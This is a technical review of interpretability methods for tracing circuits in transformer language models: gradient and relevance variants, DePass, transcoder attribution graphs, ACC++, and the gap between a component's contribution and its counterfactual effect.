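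Edin and colleagues' method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass unchanged. For the backward pass, it recomputes the weights at a temperature of 2, dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax, which makes the weights more even. In the example, they become 0.450, 0.450 and 0.100. With these weights, the formula gives gradients of 0.045 and a joint estimate of 0.271, much closer to 0.309.

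GIM combines this with two changes also used in LRP. It freezes the normalization divisor, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies queries by keys, attention weights by values, or the two sides of a gated MLP. It finds circuits by using the resulting coefficients in edge attribution patching, so it still needs a counterfactual prompt.

Edin and colleagues found this kind of compensation in every input they examined. It occurred an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than expected from ablating each separately, and the temperature adjustment gave a better estimate of the joint effect than the ordinary gradient did.

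It is less clear that the temperature adjustment gives better explanations. Edin and colleagues tested how well GIM ranked input tokens when each of its three changes was removed in turn. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2 2B, deleting the top-ranked tokens lowered the model's output by 0.59 with full GIM, where a larger drop is better, compared with 0.53 without the temperature adjustment, 0.37 without the frozen divisor and 0.09 without the halving. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing the temperature adjustment improved this measure on five of six datasets. The two older changes seem to matter more than the temperature adjustment, at least for scoring tokens.

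Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the joint effect is the right quantity to estimate only if an upstream change would alter all the competing attention scores together, which is an assumption built into GIM. They also call halving the gradient too coarse for individual components. For example, the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries but not the keys at the earlier names. Replacing one of these heads therefore changes the attention scores for those names through the query alone, and halving the gradient gives only half of the actual change.

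### Propagating the target token backward

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, describe the backward pass in terms of a target. At the output, the target is the unembedding vector of the token to be explained. Each layer then adds what its attention heads and MLP send back:

target before the layer = target after the layer + vectors sent back by the MLP and the heads

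Layer-wise target propagation (LTP) scores a component by taking the dot product of its output with the target at that point. The target has the same role as the coefficient in LRP. LTP needs no counterfactual prompt and scores all the heads and neurons in one backward pass.

LTP adds adjustable weights for the different routes. By default, half of what a head sends back goes through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys. In a gated MLP, each side gets half. LTP also freezes the normalization divisor and the activation ratio, and uses AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax. With the default weights, its equations therefore appear to give the same coefficients as AttnLRP. The main experiments compare LTP with gradients, attribution patching and IFR but not with any version of LRP, so they don't show an advantage over the method most similar to it.

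| Method | Attention weights in the backward pass | Where it halves products | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Ordinary gradient | Gated MLPs | Yes |
| RelP, Arora and colleagues | Frozen | Gated MLPs | Optional |
| GIM | Gradient at a higher temperature | Attention and gated MLPs | Yes |
| LTP | Ordinary gradient | Attention and gated MLPs, with adjustable shares | No |

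Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with activation patching on 200 IOI prompts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Across all 1,024 heads, the two methods' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80, and 14 heads were in the top 20 of both. The rank correlation was only 0.39, but about 900 of the heads had almost no effect when patched, so their order is mostly noise. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the scores always had the same sign, which is strong agreement for a method that doesn't use the counterfactual prompt.

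When they ranked heads and neurons together and restored them in order, LTP was clearly best on factual prompts but not on IOI. Its average recovery on IOI was 86.9, slightly better than attribution patching (84.4) but worse than ranking attention heads by the size of their activations (93.1). The average doesn't show LTP's best result, which came from restoring only about 0.001 percent of the components. This raised the probability of the right name above the full model's, and restoring more components lowered that probability again.

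Jantsch and colleagues partly blame the choice of a single logit as the target. If the target is the "Mary" logit alone, a head that makes "Mary" more likely by lowering the "John" logit receives no relevance for doing so. For IOI, one could avoid this by starting from the difference between the two unembedding vectors.

Jantsch and colleagues varied the weights given to different routes on factual prompts. Token scores were best with 50 to 70 percent of the weight on the content routes, meaning the values and the ungated side of the MLP. Head and neuron scores were best with about 20 percent on those routes and 80 percent on queries, keys and gates. This is evidence against freezing attention when selecting components, although it comes from one dataset. It also suggests that the equal weights they used elsewhere are a compromise between scoring tokens and scoring components.

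### Pruning individual weights

LRP can also score the model's parameters. The relevance that a neuron passes back to one of its inputs also measures the relevance of the weight connecting them. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025), Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues average these scores over a set of reference prompts and set the least relevant weights to zero. They stop before the model's performance on the task falls below a chosen threshold, and the remaining weights are the circuit.

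The reference prompts determine what the circuit is for. Scores from general web text show which weights the model can do without on most tasks, which is useful for compression, while scores from IOI prompts show which weights it needs for IOI. To remove an unwanted behaviour such as toxic output, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues compare scores from toxic prompts with scores from general text and remove the weights that matter mainly for the toxic prompts, without retraining.

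Relevance can be negative, so the ranking needs care. As the formula is written, the method sorts the averages from lowest to highest and prunes from the bottom, so it removes weights with strongly negative relevance before weights with no relevance. On IOI, this would tend to remove the negative name movers first.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues argue that circuits of weights are easier to interpret because they stay the same for every input, whereas a circuit of activations describes particular prompts. But a weight acts at every token position, so a list of weights doesn't show that the name movers read from "Mary" or that the S-inhibition heads act at the end of the sentence. Recovering those steps would still require tracing activations through the pruned model.

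## Tracing many sources or features in a single run

A backward relevance pass has to run again for every new target, and CD-T has to run again for every new source. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) carries many sources forward together. It splits the residual stream at each token position into one vector per source and passes all the vectors through the remaining layers. At every layer the vectors add up to the model's actual residual stream, so one pass shows how much each source contributes to every later state, including the logits.

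If the sources are the input tokens, each position's stack starts with that token's embedding in its own slot and zeros in the others. To score attention heads, Hong and colleagues give one slot to each head in a layer and one more to whatever was already in the stream, so each layer's heads need a separate pass. A stack with 100 slots takes about 100 times as much memory as the ordinary residual stream.

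Like IFR, DePass freezes the normalization divisor and the attention weights, so it can apply normalization and attention to each vector separately, but it needs a different rule for the MLPs.

### Sharing out a neuron's output

DePass keeps each neuron's activation at its value in the ordinary run and divides the neuron's output vector among the sources:

share of source m = exp(aₘ) / Σₙ exp(aₙ)

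where aₘ is the dot product of the neuron's input weights with source m's vector. This is a softmax over the sources. Suppose three sources contribute 2, 1 and −1 to the input of a ReLU neuron, which therefore has an activation of 2.

| Source | Contribution to the input | DePass share | Credit under DePass | Credit with the ratio frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 70.5% | 1.41 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 26.0% | 0.52 | 1 |
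| C | −1 | 3.5% | 0.07 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |

Source C lowers the neuron's activation, yet it gets a small positive share. Under this rule no source can have a negative share of a neuron's output, which hides suppression inside the MLPs. A source that contributes nothing also gets credit, because exp(0) is 1. If one token contributes 1 to a neuron's input and 20 others contribute 0, the first token gets 12 percent of the output and the other 20 split the rest.

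The shares also depend on how finely we divide the sources. For the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", DePass gave 6.16 to the token "Catal" and 1.27 to "onia", or 7.43 in total. When it treated the whole word as one source, the word got 6.38, and the scores of the other words rose to make up the difference.

The published equations leave some details unspecified. The source vectors enter the softmax before normalization, although their scale affects the result. Doubling the contributions in the table, for example, would raise A's share from 71 to 88 percent. The main equations also cover only ungated MLPs, but the Llama and Qwen models in the experiments have gated ones.

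The stack always reconstructs the original hidden state, but so would any other split, as with CD-T. Reconstruction is therefore weak support for Hong and colleagues' claim that the method is faithful. Their direct comparison on Llama 2 7B chat, using factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", is better evidence. When they removed the top-ranked 10 percent of tokens, the probability of the right answer changed by 80.8 percent with the softmax rule and 59.4 percent when each source got its linear contribution. The softmax rule also did better when they kept only the top-ranked tokens. It may do better because softmax shares stay between zero and one even when contributions nearly cancel.

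### Tests on tokens, heads and internal states

On factual prompts and IOI in Llama 2 13B chat, removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest changed the answer's probability more than removing those chosen by gradients or attention weights. The methods performed about equally when only the top tokens were kept, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. The comparison doesn't include LRP or ALTI-Logit, both of which beat plain gradients on the subject-verb tests.

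A more interesting test traces an internal state instead of a logit. Hong and colleagues put a false statement before each question and trained linear classifiers to detect untruthful hidden states. An earlier method, TACS, removes the tokens whose own hidden states look untruthful. DePass traces those states back to the input tokens that pushed them in the untruthful direction, then removes the same number of tokens as TACS.

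On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 60.6 percent right without the false statement and 3.3 percent with it. TACS raised accuracy to 16.0 percent and DePass raised it to 59.2 percent. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were on Qwen2 models. These results are good evidence that the scores can locate where an internal state came from. However, removing words from a false statement also makes it harder to read, and the comparison has no control that removes random tokens from the statement.

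Hong and colleagues zeroed the highest-ranked heads and neurons in Llama 2 7B chat. Accuracy on IOI and factual recall fell more with DePass's ranking than with rankings by vector length, activation size or activation × gradient. The comparison did not include RelP, which treats MLPs more carefully than a plain gradient does.

DePass can also split a state by direction. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Hong and colleagues separated the part of the layer-15 state that identifies the prompt's language from the rest, and propagated both parts to the output. For a question about a Dutch mathematician's native language, the remainder favoured tokens such as "Dutch" and "Holland" whether the prompt was in English, French or German. The language part favoured common words from the prompt's language, such as "nicht" and "eine". These are individual examples, but they show DePass separating two effects that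 a single relevance score per component would combine.

### Learned features as nodes

The same stack can explain a feature from a sparse autoencoder. In a sentence about urban planning, a climate change feature in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B had an activation of 15.7 at the word "change". DePass attributed 16.5 to the preceding word, "climate", −1.9 to the opening word, "In", and smaller amounts to other tokens.

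Building a whole circuit out of features requires features at every layer and a way to trace connections through the MLPs between them. Transcoders provide both. A transcoder is a wide network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. Because it replaces the MLP's computation, rather than describing a single activation as an autoencoder does, each of its features reads from one direction and writes to another.

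*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) combines autoencoders and transcoders to analyse circuits in GPT-2 small for brackets, repeated sequences and indirect object identification (IOI). He et al. (2024) use dictionaries of features to discover circuits without patching. Ameisen et al. (2025) apply the approach in attribution graphs, using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers.

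With the attention weights and normalization divisors frozen, everything between two features is linear:

edge from s to t = activation of s · (t's reading direction · J · s's writing direction)

where J is the combined matrix for the frozen steps between them. Suppose feature s has an activation of 2 and a writing direction of (1, 0.5), so it adds (2, 1) to the residual stream. A head copies this vector to a later position with an attention weight of 0.5, and normalization divides it by 2 along the way. If t reads in the direction (1, 1), the edge is

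0.5 · (2 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

The edges into t, together with those from the embeddings and the constant terms, add up exactly to the input of its activation function. DePass needs a sharing rule because its sources pass through the MLP's nonlinearity, but here the nonlinearity is inside a node, so no edge crosses it. But the graph contains only active features, so it doesn't show what kept the others inactive.

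This exactness applies to a model in which transcoders have replaced the MLPs, and transcoders are imperfect copies. To recover the original activations on a given prompt, the graph needs an error term for each replaced MLP:

error = actual MLP output − transcoder output

Adding the error as a constant restores the sum, and the error can have edges to later features. But it has no readable meaning and no incoming edges to explain its value. A graph can therefore account for every logit and still leave much of the computation unexplained. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by applying RelP to the model's own neurons. On subject-verb agreement, their neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits of autoencoder features.

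Frozen attention is a separate limitation. In the example, the edge would halve if the attention weight were 0.25 instead of 0.5, but the graph doesn't show why the weight is 0.5. Ge and colleagues therefore claim strict linearity for the MLPs and the heads' value and output matrices, but not for the queries and keys.

The attention score is a product of two sums, one over features at the query position and one over features at the key position, so it can be expanded into one term for each pair of features. This expansion is exact apart from error and bias terms, but 50 active features at each position produce 2,500 terms.

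### Finding what a head responds to

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, take the directions from the head instead of from a trained dictionary. Combining the query and key matrices gives one matrix Ω for each head. Biases and scaling aside, the score between the query position i and the key position j is

scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢ · Ω · xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two residual stream vectors. Singular value decomposition writes Ω as a sum of simple matrices, each of which pairs one direction on the query side with one on the key side:

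scoreᵢⱼ = Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) · σₖ · (vₖ · xⱼ)

The number σₖ is the strength of the pair. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs, although the residual stream has 768 coordinates. A term is large only if each position has a substantial component along its own direction.

Franco and Crovella then discard as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 9, 1, 0.5 and −2, the last three add up to −0.5, so only the 9 remains. In GPT-2 small, typically 20 or fewer terms remained, and often just two or three.

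The residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so the remaining directions can be traced to particular heads. Suppose the residual stream at the query position has a component of 2 along u₁, and one S-inhibition head supplied 1.6 of it. That head then accounts for 80 percent of the query side of the term, even if it wrote nothing in the direction of the answer.

The test used 256 IOI prompts. It covered only cases where a head put more than half of its attention on one token, and it excluded attention to the first token. The traces generally recovered heads with known roles and revealed redundant paths. Most of the connections had a causal effect on the model's performance. This version traced signals only from attention heads, not from MLPs.

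### Accounting for the softmax

A high score leads to a high attention weight only if the competing scores are lower. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore look for signals that cause the attention itself. Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), searches for a small set of components and directions without which the head wouldn't have attended to the token. It replaces the softmax with a linear measure, which Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, call relative attention:

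relative attention to j = score of j − average score of the other positions

Averaging the other positions' scores can obscure a strong competitor. The first position has a relative attention of 4.5 whether the scores are 3, 3 and −6 or 3, −1.5 and −1.5, but its weight is 0.50 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

ACC++, from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, works with the actual softmax. Its candidates are all combinations of an earlier component and a singular direction. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, that makes about 7,500. The method goes through four steps, separately for the query side and the key side:

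1. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every position the head can attend to.
2. Rank the candidates with integrated gradients, using the attention weight on the chosen token as the output.
3. Subtract the highest-ranked candidate from the scores and recompute the softmax.
4. Repeat step 3 until the weight falls below a threshold, which for IOI is 2.5 divided by the number of available positions.

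Suppose a head can attend to 14 tokens, with a score of 5 for "Mary" and 0 for each of the other 13. The weight on "Mary" is then 0.92. Three candidates add 3, 1.5 and 0.5 to the score of "Mary" alone. Subtracting the first lowers the weight to 0.36, and also subtracting the second lowers it to 0.11. This is below the threshold of 0.18, so the trace includes those two and omits the third. A candidate that added 2 to every position's score would rank at zero, because it wouldn't change the softmax.

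The subtraction is a small intervention that recalculates only one row of one head's attention weights. ACC++ does not rerun the model, so the result shows what caused the attention but not how it affected the answer. To build a circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the logits and repeats the search for each attention head it reaches.

Using the real softmax made the traces much smaller. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, ACC averaged 688 nodes and 7,086 edges per prompt, while ACC++ averaged 87 and 215. In GPT-2 small, the counts fell from 205 nodes and 639 edges to 85 and 154. A head can count as several nodes, one for each pair of tokens it links. Franco and colleagues report that the ACC++ circuits match the reference circuits about as well as the ACC circuits do. Removing the signals barely altered the residual stream but changed IOI performance far more than removing random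 ones.

### IOI with the names in either order

ACC++ builds a separate circuit for each prompt, so Franco and colleagues could compare IOI prompts that mention the indirect object first with those that mention the subject first. The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clean groups by name order, but those in Pythia-160M grouped by sentence wording.

In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal to "Kelly" that an automatic labelling system describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Head (8, 6), an S-inhibition head, writes the same signal to the final "to", so the query and key of the name mover (9, 9) match and it attends to "Kelly". If the indirect object comes first in the pair, this signal can't identify it, and (9, 9) responds to more general signals about repeated structure.

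This explains the head's attention in more detail than patching a whole head would, but the labels are less reliable than the connections. A language model wrote the labels, and another judged whether they fit a signal's strongest contexts better than random ones, so passing means only that a label is better than chance. In GPT-2 small, 63 percent of signals passed, compared with 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B.

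Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different edges, but edges specific to one frequency range also helped with the others. In models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most ranges kept at least 99 percent of circuit performance.

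Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test for differences in the features inside a component, so their result doesn't rule out two mechanisms at (9, 9). Testing each IOI circuit on prompts with the other name order would give stronger evidence than the grouping alone.

Franco and colleagues also compared IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Earlier work with path patching had shown that a multilingual model can reuse the same heads across languages. Using ACC++, they found that the signals between those heads were partly specific to each language, and more similar in related languages. The correlation with the languages' family distance was 0.88 in the multilingual model mGPT, but this is based on only six pairs of languages.

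### Values, queries and keys

In the Jack-and-Kelly prompt, DePass and attribution graphs can trace what the name mover head copies from "Kelly" into the output. They treat the head's attention to "Kelly" as fixed, so they give head (8, 6) no credit for causing that attention. ACC++ does trace the causes of attention, because its edges run through queries and keys, but it doesn't trace what supplied the value that the head copied.

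| | DePass | Attribution graphs | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Frozen | Frozen | Traced to earlier signals |
| Content that a head copies | Traced | Traced | Not traced |
| MLPs | Output shared by a softmax | Replaced by learned features | Tracing stops there |
| Needs a trained dictionary | No | Yes | No |

If an MLP wrote the signal that attracted a head's attention, ACC++ can identify the MLP but not the inputs that made it write the signal. This last gap matters for tasks like greater-than. Low-rank sparse attention, a recent method that Franco and colleagues cite, instead extends the dictionary approach to the attention layers, so they too become learned approximations.

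Combining ACC++ with a frozen-attention tracer such as DePass would help explain both where a head attends and what information it passes on, but the results couldn't be ranked together. A DePass score is a share of a logit, while ACC++ selects signals by whether removing them pushes an attention weight below a threshold. A signal can therefore be essential to a head's attention even if the head contributes almost nothing to the answer.

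## Contribution to an output versus the effect of changing a component

A component's contribution is its share of the output that the model actually produced. Its counterfactual effect is the change in the output when a researcher replaces the component's activation and the rest of the model recomputes. For components c₁ to cₙ and an output y:

share(c₁) + … + share(cₙ) = y

effect(c) = y(original run) − y(run with c replaced)

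The first line is a single equation for all the components, so dividing y among them requires a rule. The second gives each component its own equation, and the effects need not add up to y. A contribution is therefore a different quantity from an effect, not a slightly noisy estimate of it that takes little compute, even though researchers often judge decomposition methods by their correlation with activation patching. Some very small functions show the difference.

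### Equal shares, different effects

Let a and b both equal 1 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual run. "Removing" a component means changing its value from 1 to 0 in the original run, and "restoring" it means changing its value from 0 to 1 in the counterfactual run.

| Output | Share of each | Effect of removing one | Effect of restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | ½ | 0 | 1 |
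| (a + b) / 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| a · b | ½ | 1 | 0 |

In the first row either component is sufficient, and in the last row both are necessary. The output is 1 in all three rows, so any rule that conserves the total and treats a and b alike must give each ½. The effects are different in each row, so no such rule can produce shares that predict them.

With two sources, the Shapley share is exactly the average of the removal effect and the restoration effect. The removal effect minus the restoration effect is the interaction term, which is −1, 0 and 1 in the three rows of the table. Averaging discards this term, which is the only thing that distinguishes sufficient causes from necessary ones. It is therefore possible to calculate the shares by patching in both directions, but not to recover the two effects from the shares alone.

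Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three cases OR, ADDER and AND gates. They show that removal finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not all the inputs of an OR gate, while restoration finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but not all those of an AND gate. (The analysis assumes that the gate feeds directly into the output.)

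The result also depends on the search procedure. ACDC removes edges one at a time, so when both inputs to an OR gate are on, it removes the first because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because removing it would change the output. Attribution patching misses both inputs because the gate, written as min(1, a + b), has zero gradient at a + b = 2.

Chen and colleagues propose searching for edges by both removal and restoration, then comparing the results. An edge found only by removal belongs to an AND gate, one found only by restoration belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER. This works only if the two searches are equally strict; otherwise, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

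### Backups and self-repair

The best-known redundancy in a language model is in the IOI circuit, where the backup name movers take over only when the main ones are disabled. This is less symmetrical than min(1, a + b), in which a and b play the same role.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, either alone would have been enough to break it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. This is called preemption, and Mueller classes the backup heads as preemption.

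In a case of preemption, a contribution score gives Suzy all the credit, as most people would. Removal gives neither thrower any credit, because the bottle breaks whichever throw we prevent. Single ablations find the first cause only if the backup is incomplete, although Mueller writes, without that condition, that they would discover the first cause and miss only the backup. Neither kind of score finds Billy unless a researcher removes Suzy and looks again, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers.

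*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. It compared two measures of each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is the change in the model's output when that layer's output changes and every other layer's output stays the same. Its total effect also includes the effect of later layers changing in response.

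On most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also damage the layers that depend on it. Outside the late layers, the two measures were poorly correlated. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, and late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's top choice lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70 percent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so it can't be the general explanation.

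Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, narrowed the test to single attention heads and widened it to ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied very widely from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

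Normalization causes some of this. In the invented model from the first section, deleting head A shrinks the divisor, which amplifies whatever is left. In real models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

Rushing and Nanda say that a head's "true effect" becomes unclear when the head has a large direct effect but other components compensate perfectly for its loss. They are less worried about circuit discovery, which only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even if their importance is greatly underestimated, they will usually stay above the threshold. Borderline components may still be misclassified.

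They also warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce, in which case self-repair may partly be an artefact of the experiment. This is an argument for contribution scores, which describe only states that occurred. But this kind of artefact doesn't account for the backup name movers, because those heads also copy names in some ordinary text, and they start doing so on IOI prompts if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

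### Components that are the same on both prompts

Suppose head A in the invented model writes (5, 0) on both the original and counterfactual prompts. It contributes 1.0 of the logit difference of 1.2, but patching has zero effect because it replaces the head's output with an identical vector.

A component can also have zero contribution but a nonzero effect. If we add a head C that writes nothing on the original prompt and (0, 5) on the counterfactual prompt, its contribution is zero. Patching its counterfactual output into the original run changes the residual stream from (7, 1) to (7, 6) and lowers the logit difference from 1.2 to 0.15, so its effect is 1.05. Patching therefore credits the head for writing nothing on the original prompt, which is reasonable when explaining why the model's answer differs between the two prompts, but odd when explaining what produced the answer.

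The closest match in a real model is the generic heads that Ferrando and Voita had to subtract from IFR's routes for IOI. Patching with the same contrasting sentences as counterfactuals gives no reason to include any of these heads that write the same thing in both cases.

The usual test of a circuit has the same limitation. It replaces all activations outside the circuit with counterfactual ones, which leaves the output of a constant head unchanged. A circuit can therefore reach a faithfulness of one while relying on heads that it leaves out. Ablating with zeros would expose this dependence, but it would also create the unnatural internal states that Rushing and Nanda warn about.

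### Writers and erasers

Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a component writes is still in the residual stream at the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this is false. They studied a four-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and measured how much of a component's output b remained in a later residual state a:

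projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing is left in the output's direction. For head 2 in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90 percent of the first-layer head's output.

To check that these heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the values that the six heads read. The ratio after that attention layer rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the six heads reading the first head's output.

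Direct logit attribution gives the writer and the erasing heads large scores of opposite sign. Over 30 samples of training text, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61 percent of the writer's apparent contribution.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit this. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution credits the writing head with raising the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". When they fed that head unrelated text instead, its score stayed the same, whereas the scores of four other high-scoring heads dropped a lot when they did the same to them. They conclude that the writing head doesn't directly contribute to the prediction.

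That conclusion mixes two problems, a constant score and an erased output. A head whose score is the same for any text is a constant component, so changing its input would not change its score even if nothing erased its output. The evidence for erasure comes from the experiment on the values. Both results concern one head in one small model.

Decomposition can account for erasure if it traces contributions back through later components. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x. With x = 1, direct logit attribution gives them 1 and −0.7. Ablating the early component with zeros lowers the logit by only 0.3, because this also stops the later component's response. A method that keeps tracing backward also gives the early component 0.3, the sum of 1 along the direct route and −0.7 through the later component.

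In this linear case, a fully traced contribution equals the total effect of zero ablation. The misleading scores come from stopping the trace at the last layer. The erasing heads in the four-layer model work mainly through their values, and methods that freeze attention weights trace those values. AttnLRP would do worse here because it halves the relevance that passes through a head's values. It would give the early component 0.65, not counting any relevance that arrives through queries and keys.

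Erasure also occurs in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, the second of two equally long vectors removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such pattern on average. When the researchers altered a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

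One of the two exceptions was GPT-2, the model researchers have used to test most decomposition methods. Direct scores may therefore look more trustworthy there than they would in a newer model.

An eraser also shows that causal dependence isn't always transitive. If it removes everything the writer added, the output depends on the eraser and the eraser depends on the writer, but the output doesn't depend on the writer. Mueller retells a philosopher's example with the same structure, in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but it would be strange to say that the boulder saved the hiker.

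A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output will drop the writer, even though the writer explains why the eraser acts. Mueller found a related gap in a published circuit for Pythia-70M. The circuit contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges led into that feature, so the circuit didn't show how the model computed it. When Mueller used the feature's own activation as the metric instead of a logit difference, the resulting circuit contained a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

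IFR keeps such local links because it scores each edge by its share of the next state. This makes the graph larger, and some of it may have little to do with the behaviour. Mueller's search also found features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the text used rather than how the model continues a sequence.

### The greater-than experiment

Ferrando and Voita use the greater-than task to argue that patching is fragile. Hanna and colleagues had contrasted prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with prompts whose start year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita ran IFR on both kinds of prompt and found almost no difference in which heads mattered. When they used start years ending in 00 instead, the known greater-than heads became less important, so those heads stood out in a comparison with the original prompts.

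They explain that choosing a year after 1701 still requires a comparison, because "00" would be wrong. They infer that patching results are subjective, since the results depend on a template that someone has to choose.

The explanation is weaker than it looks, because the "00" prompts also rule out an ending, since 1700 isn't later than itself. The "01" prompts rule out two endings, only one more, and the explanation relies heavily on that small difference.

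The inference also has a gap, because the experiment compares IFR scores on different prompts but doesn't include patching with a "00" contrast. Hanna and colleagues discovered these heads by patching with the "01" contrast. The heads bring the start year to the MLPs on both prompts, and only the year differs. A count of active edges can't show that difference, just as it couldn't for the previous-token heads in IOI. The lack of a difference in IFR scores at "01" is therefore stronger evidence of a limitation in IFR than of one in patching.

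A different counterfactual can still give a different circuit. Mueller and colleagues accept this in MIB but draw the opposite conclusion, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, so researchers should choose it deliberately and keep it fixed when they compare methods. With "01" as the contrast, patching finds the components that carry the information that the year is 32 rather than 01. With a prompt that doesn't mention years, it would also find the components that recognize that a year comes next. The circuits differ because the two contrasts test different things, not because either result is unstable.

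This reply is convincing as long as the researcher states the contrast, but it doesn't justify a paper that patches with one template and calls the result "the greater-than circuit". IFR also involves such choices, since its output depends on the threshold and, as the axes example showed, on the coordinates of the residual stream.

### Whether a contribution is a cause

Interpretability researchers mostly use "causal" for methods that intervene. This usage is based on the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalized in 1973. In that theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. MIB cites several authors who hold that causal analysis distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from other ways of studying models.

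On this view, a decomposition score is at best a hypothesis that an intervention has to confirm. Mueller argues that in IFR, similarity between a vector and the sum it contributes to doesn't guarantee that the resulting graph is a faithful causal graph. He accepts that methods without counterfactuals can also be used to look for mechanisms, but expects them to be less faithful on average.

This position has a practical basis. Many alternatives to the counterfactual theory exist because experiments are often impossible. For example, a doctor can't both give a patient a treatment and withhold it. But anyone with access to a neural network's weights can set any activation to any value and rerun the model.

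A contribution is computed from the model's weights and the activations of a single run, so the path it describes exists in the model. This makes it more than a correlation, which is a pattern across many inputs and can arise between two things that have no connection. But a contribution gives no information about how the model would have behaved if a component had been changed.

Wesley Salmon's philosophical theory of causation fits contributions better. It holds that a cause passes a conserved quantity to its effect, as one billiard ball passes momentum to another. Mueller finds this appealing and sees a similar idea in IFR, but he leaves open what the conserved quantity in a transformer would be.

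A vector in the residual stream stays there until something cancels it. But a conserved quantity must also be preserved through attention and MLPs, where the sum holds only because a rule assigns the interaction terms. Unlike the conservation of momentum, which is a physical law, the conservation of relevance follows from the rules LRP's designers chose. Other rules divide the same total differently.

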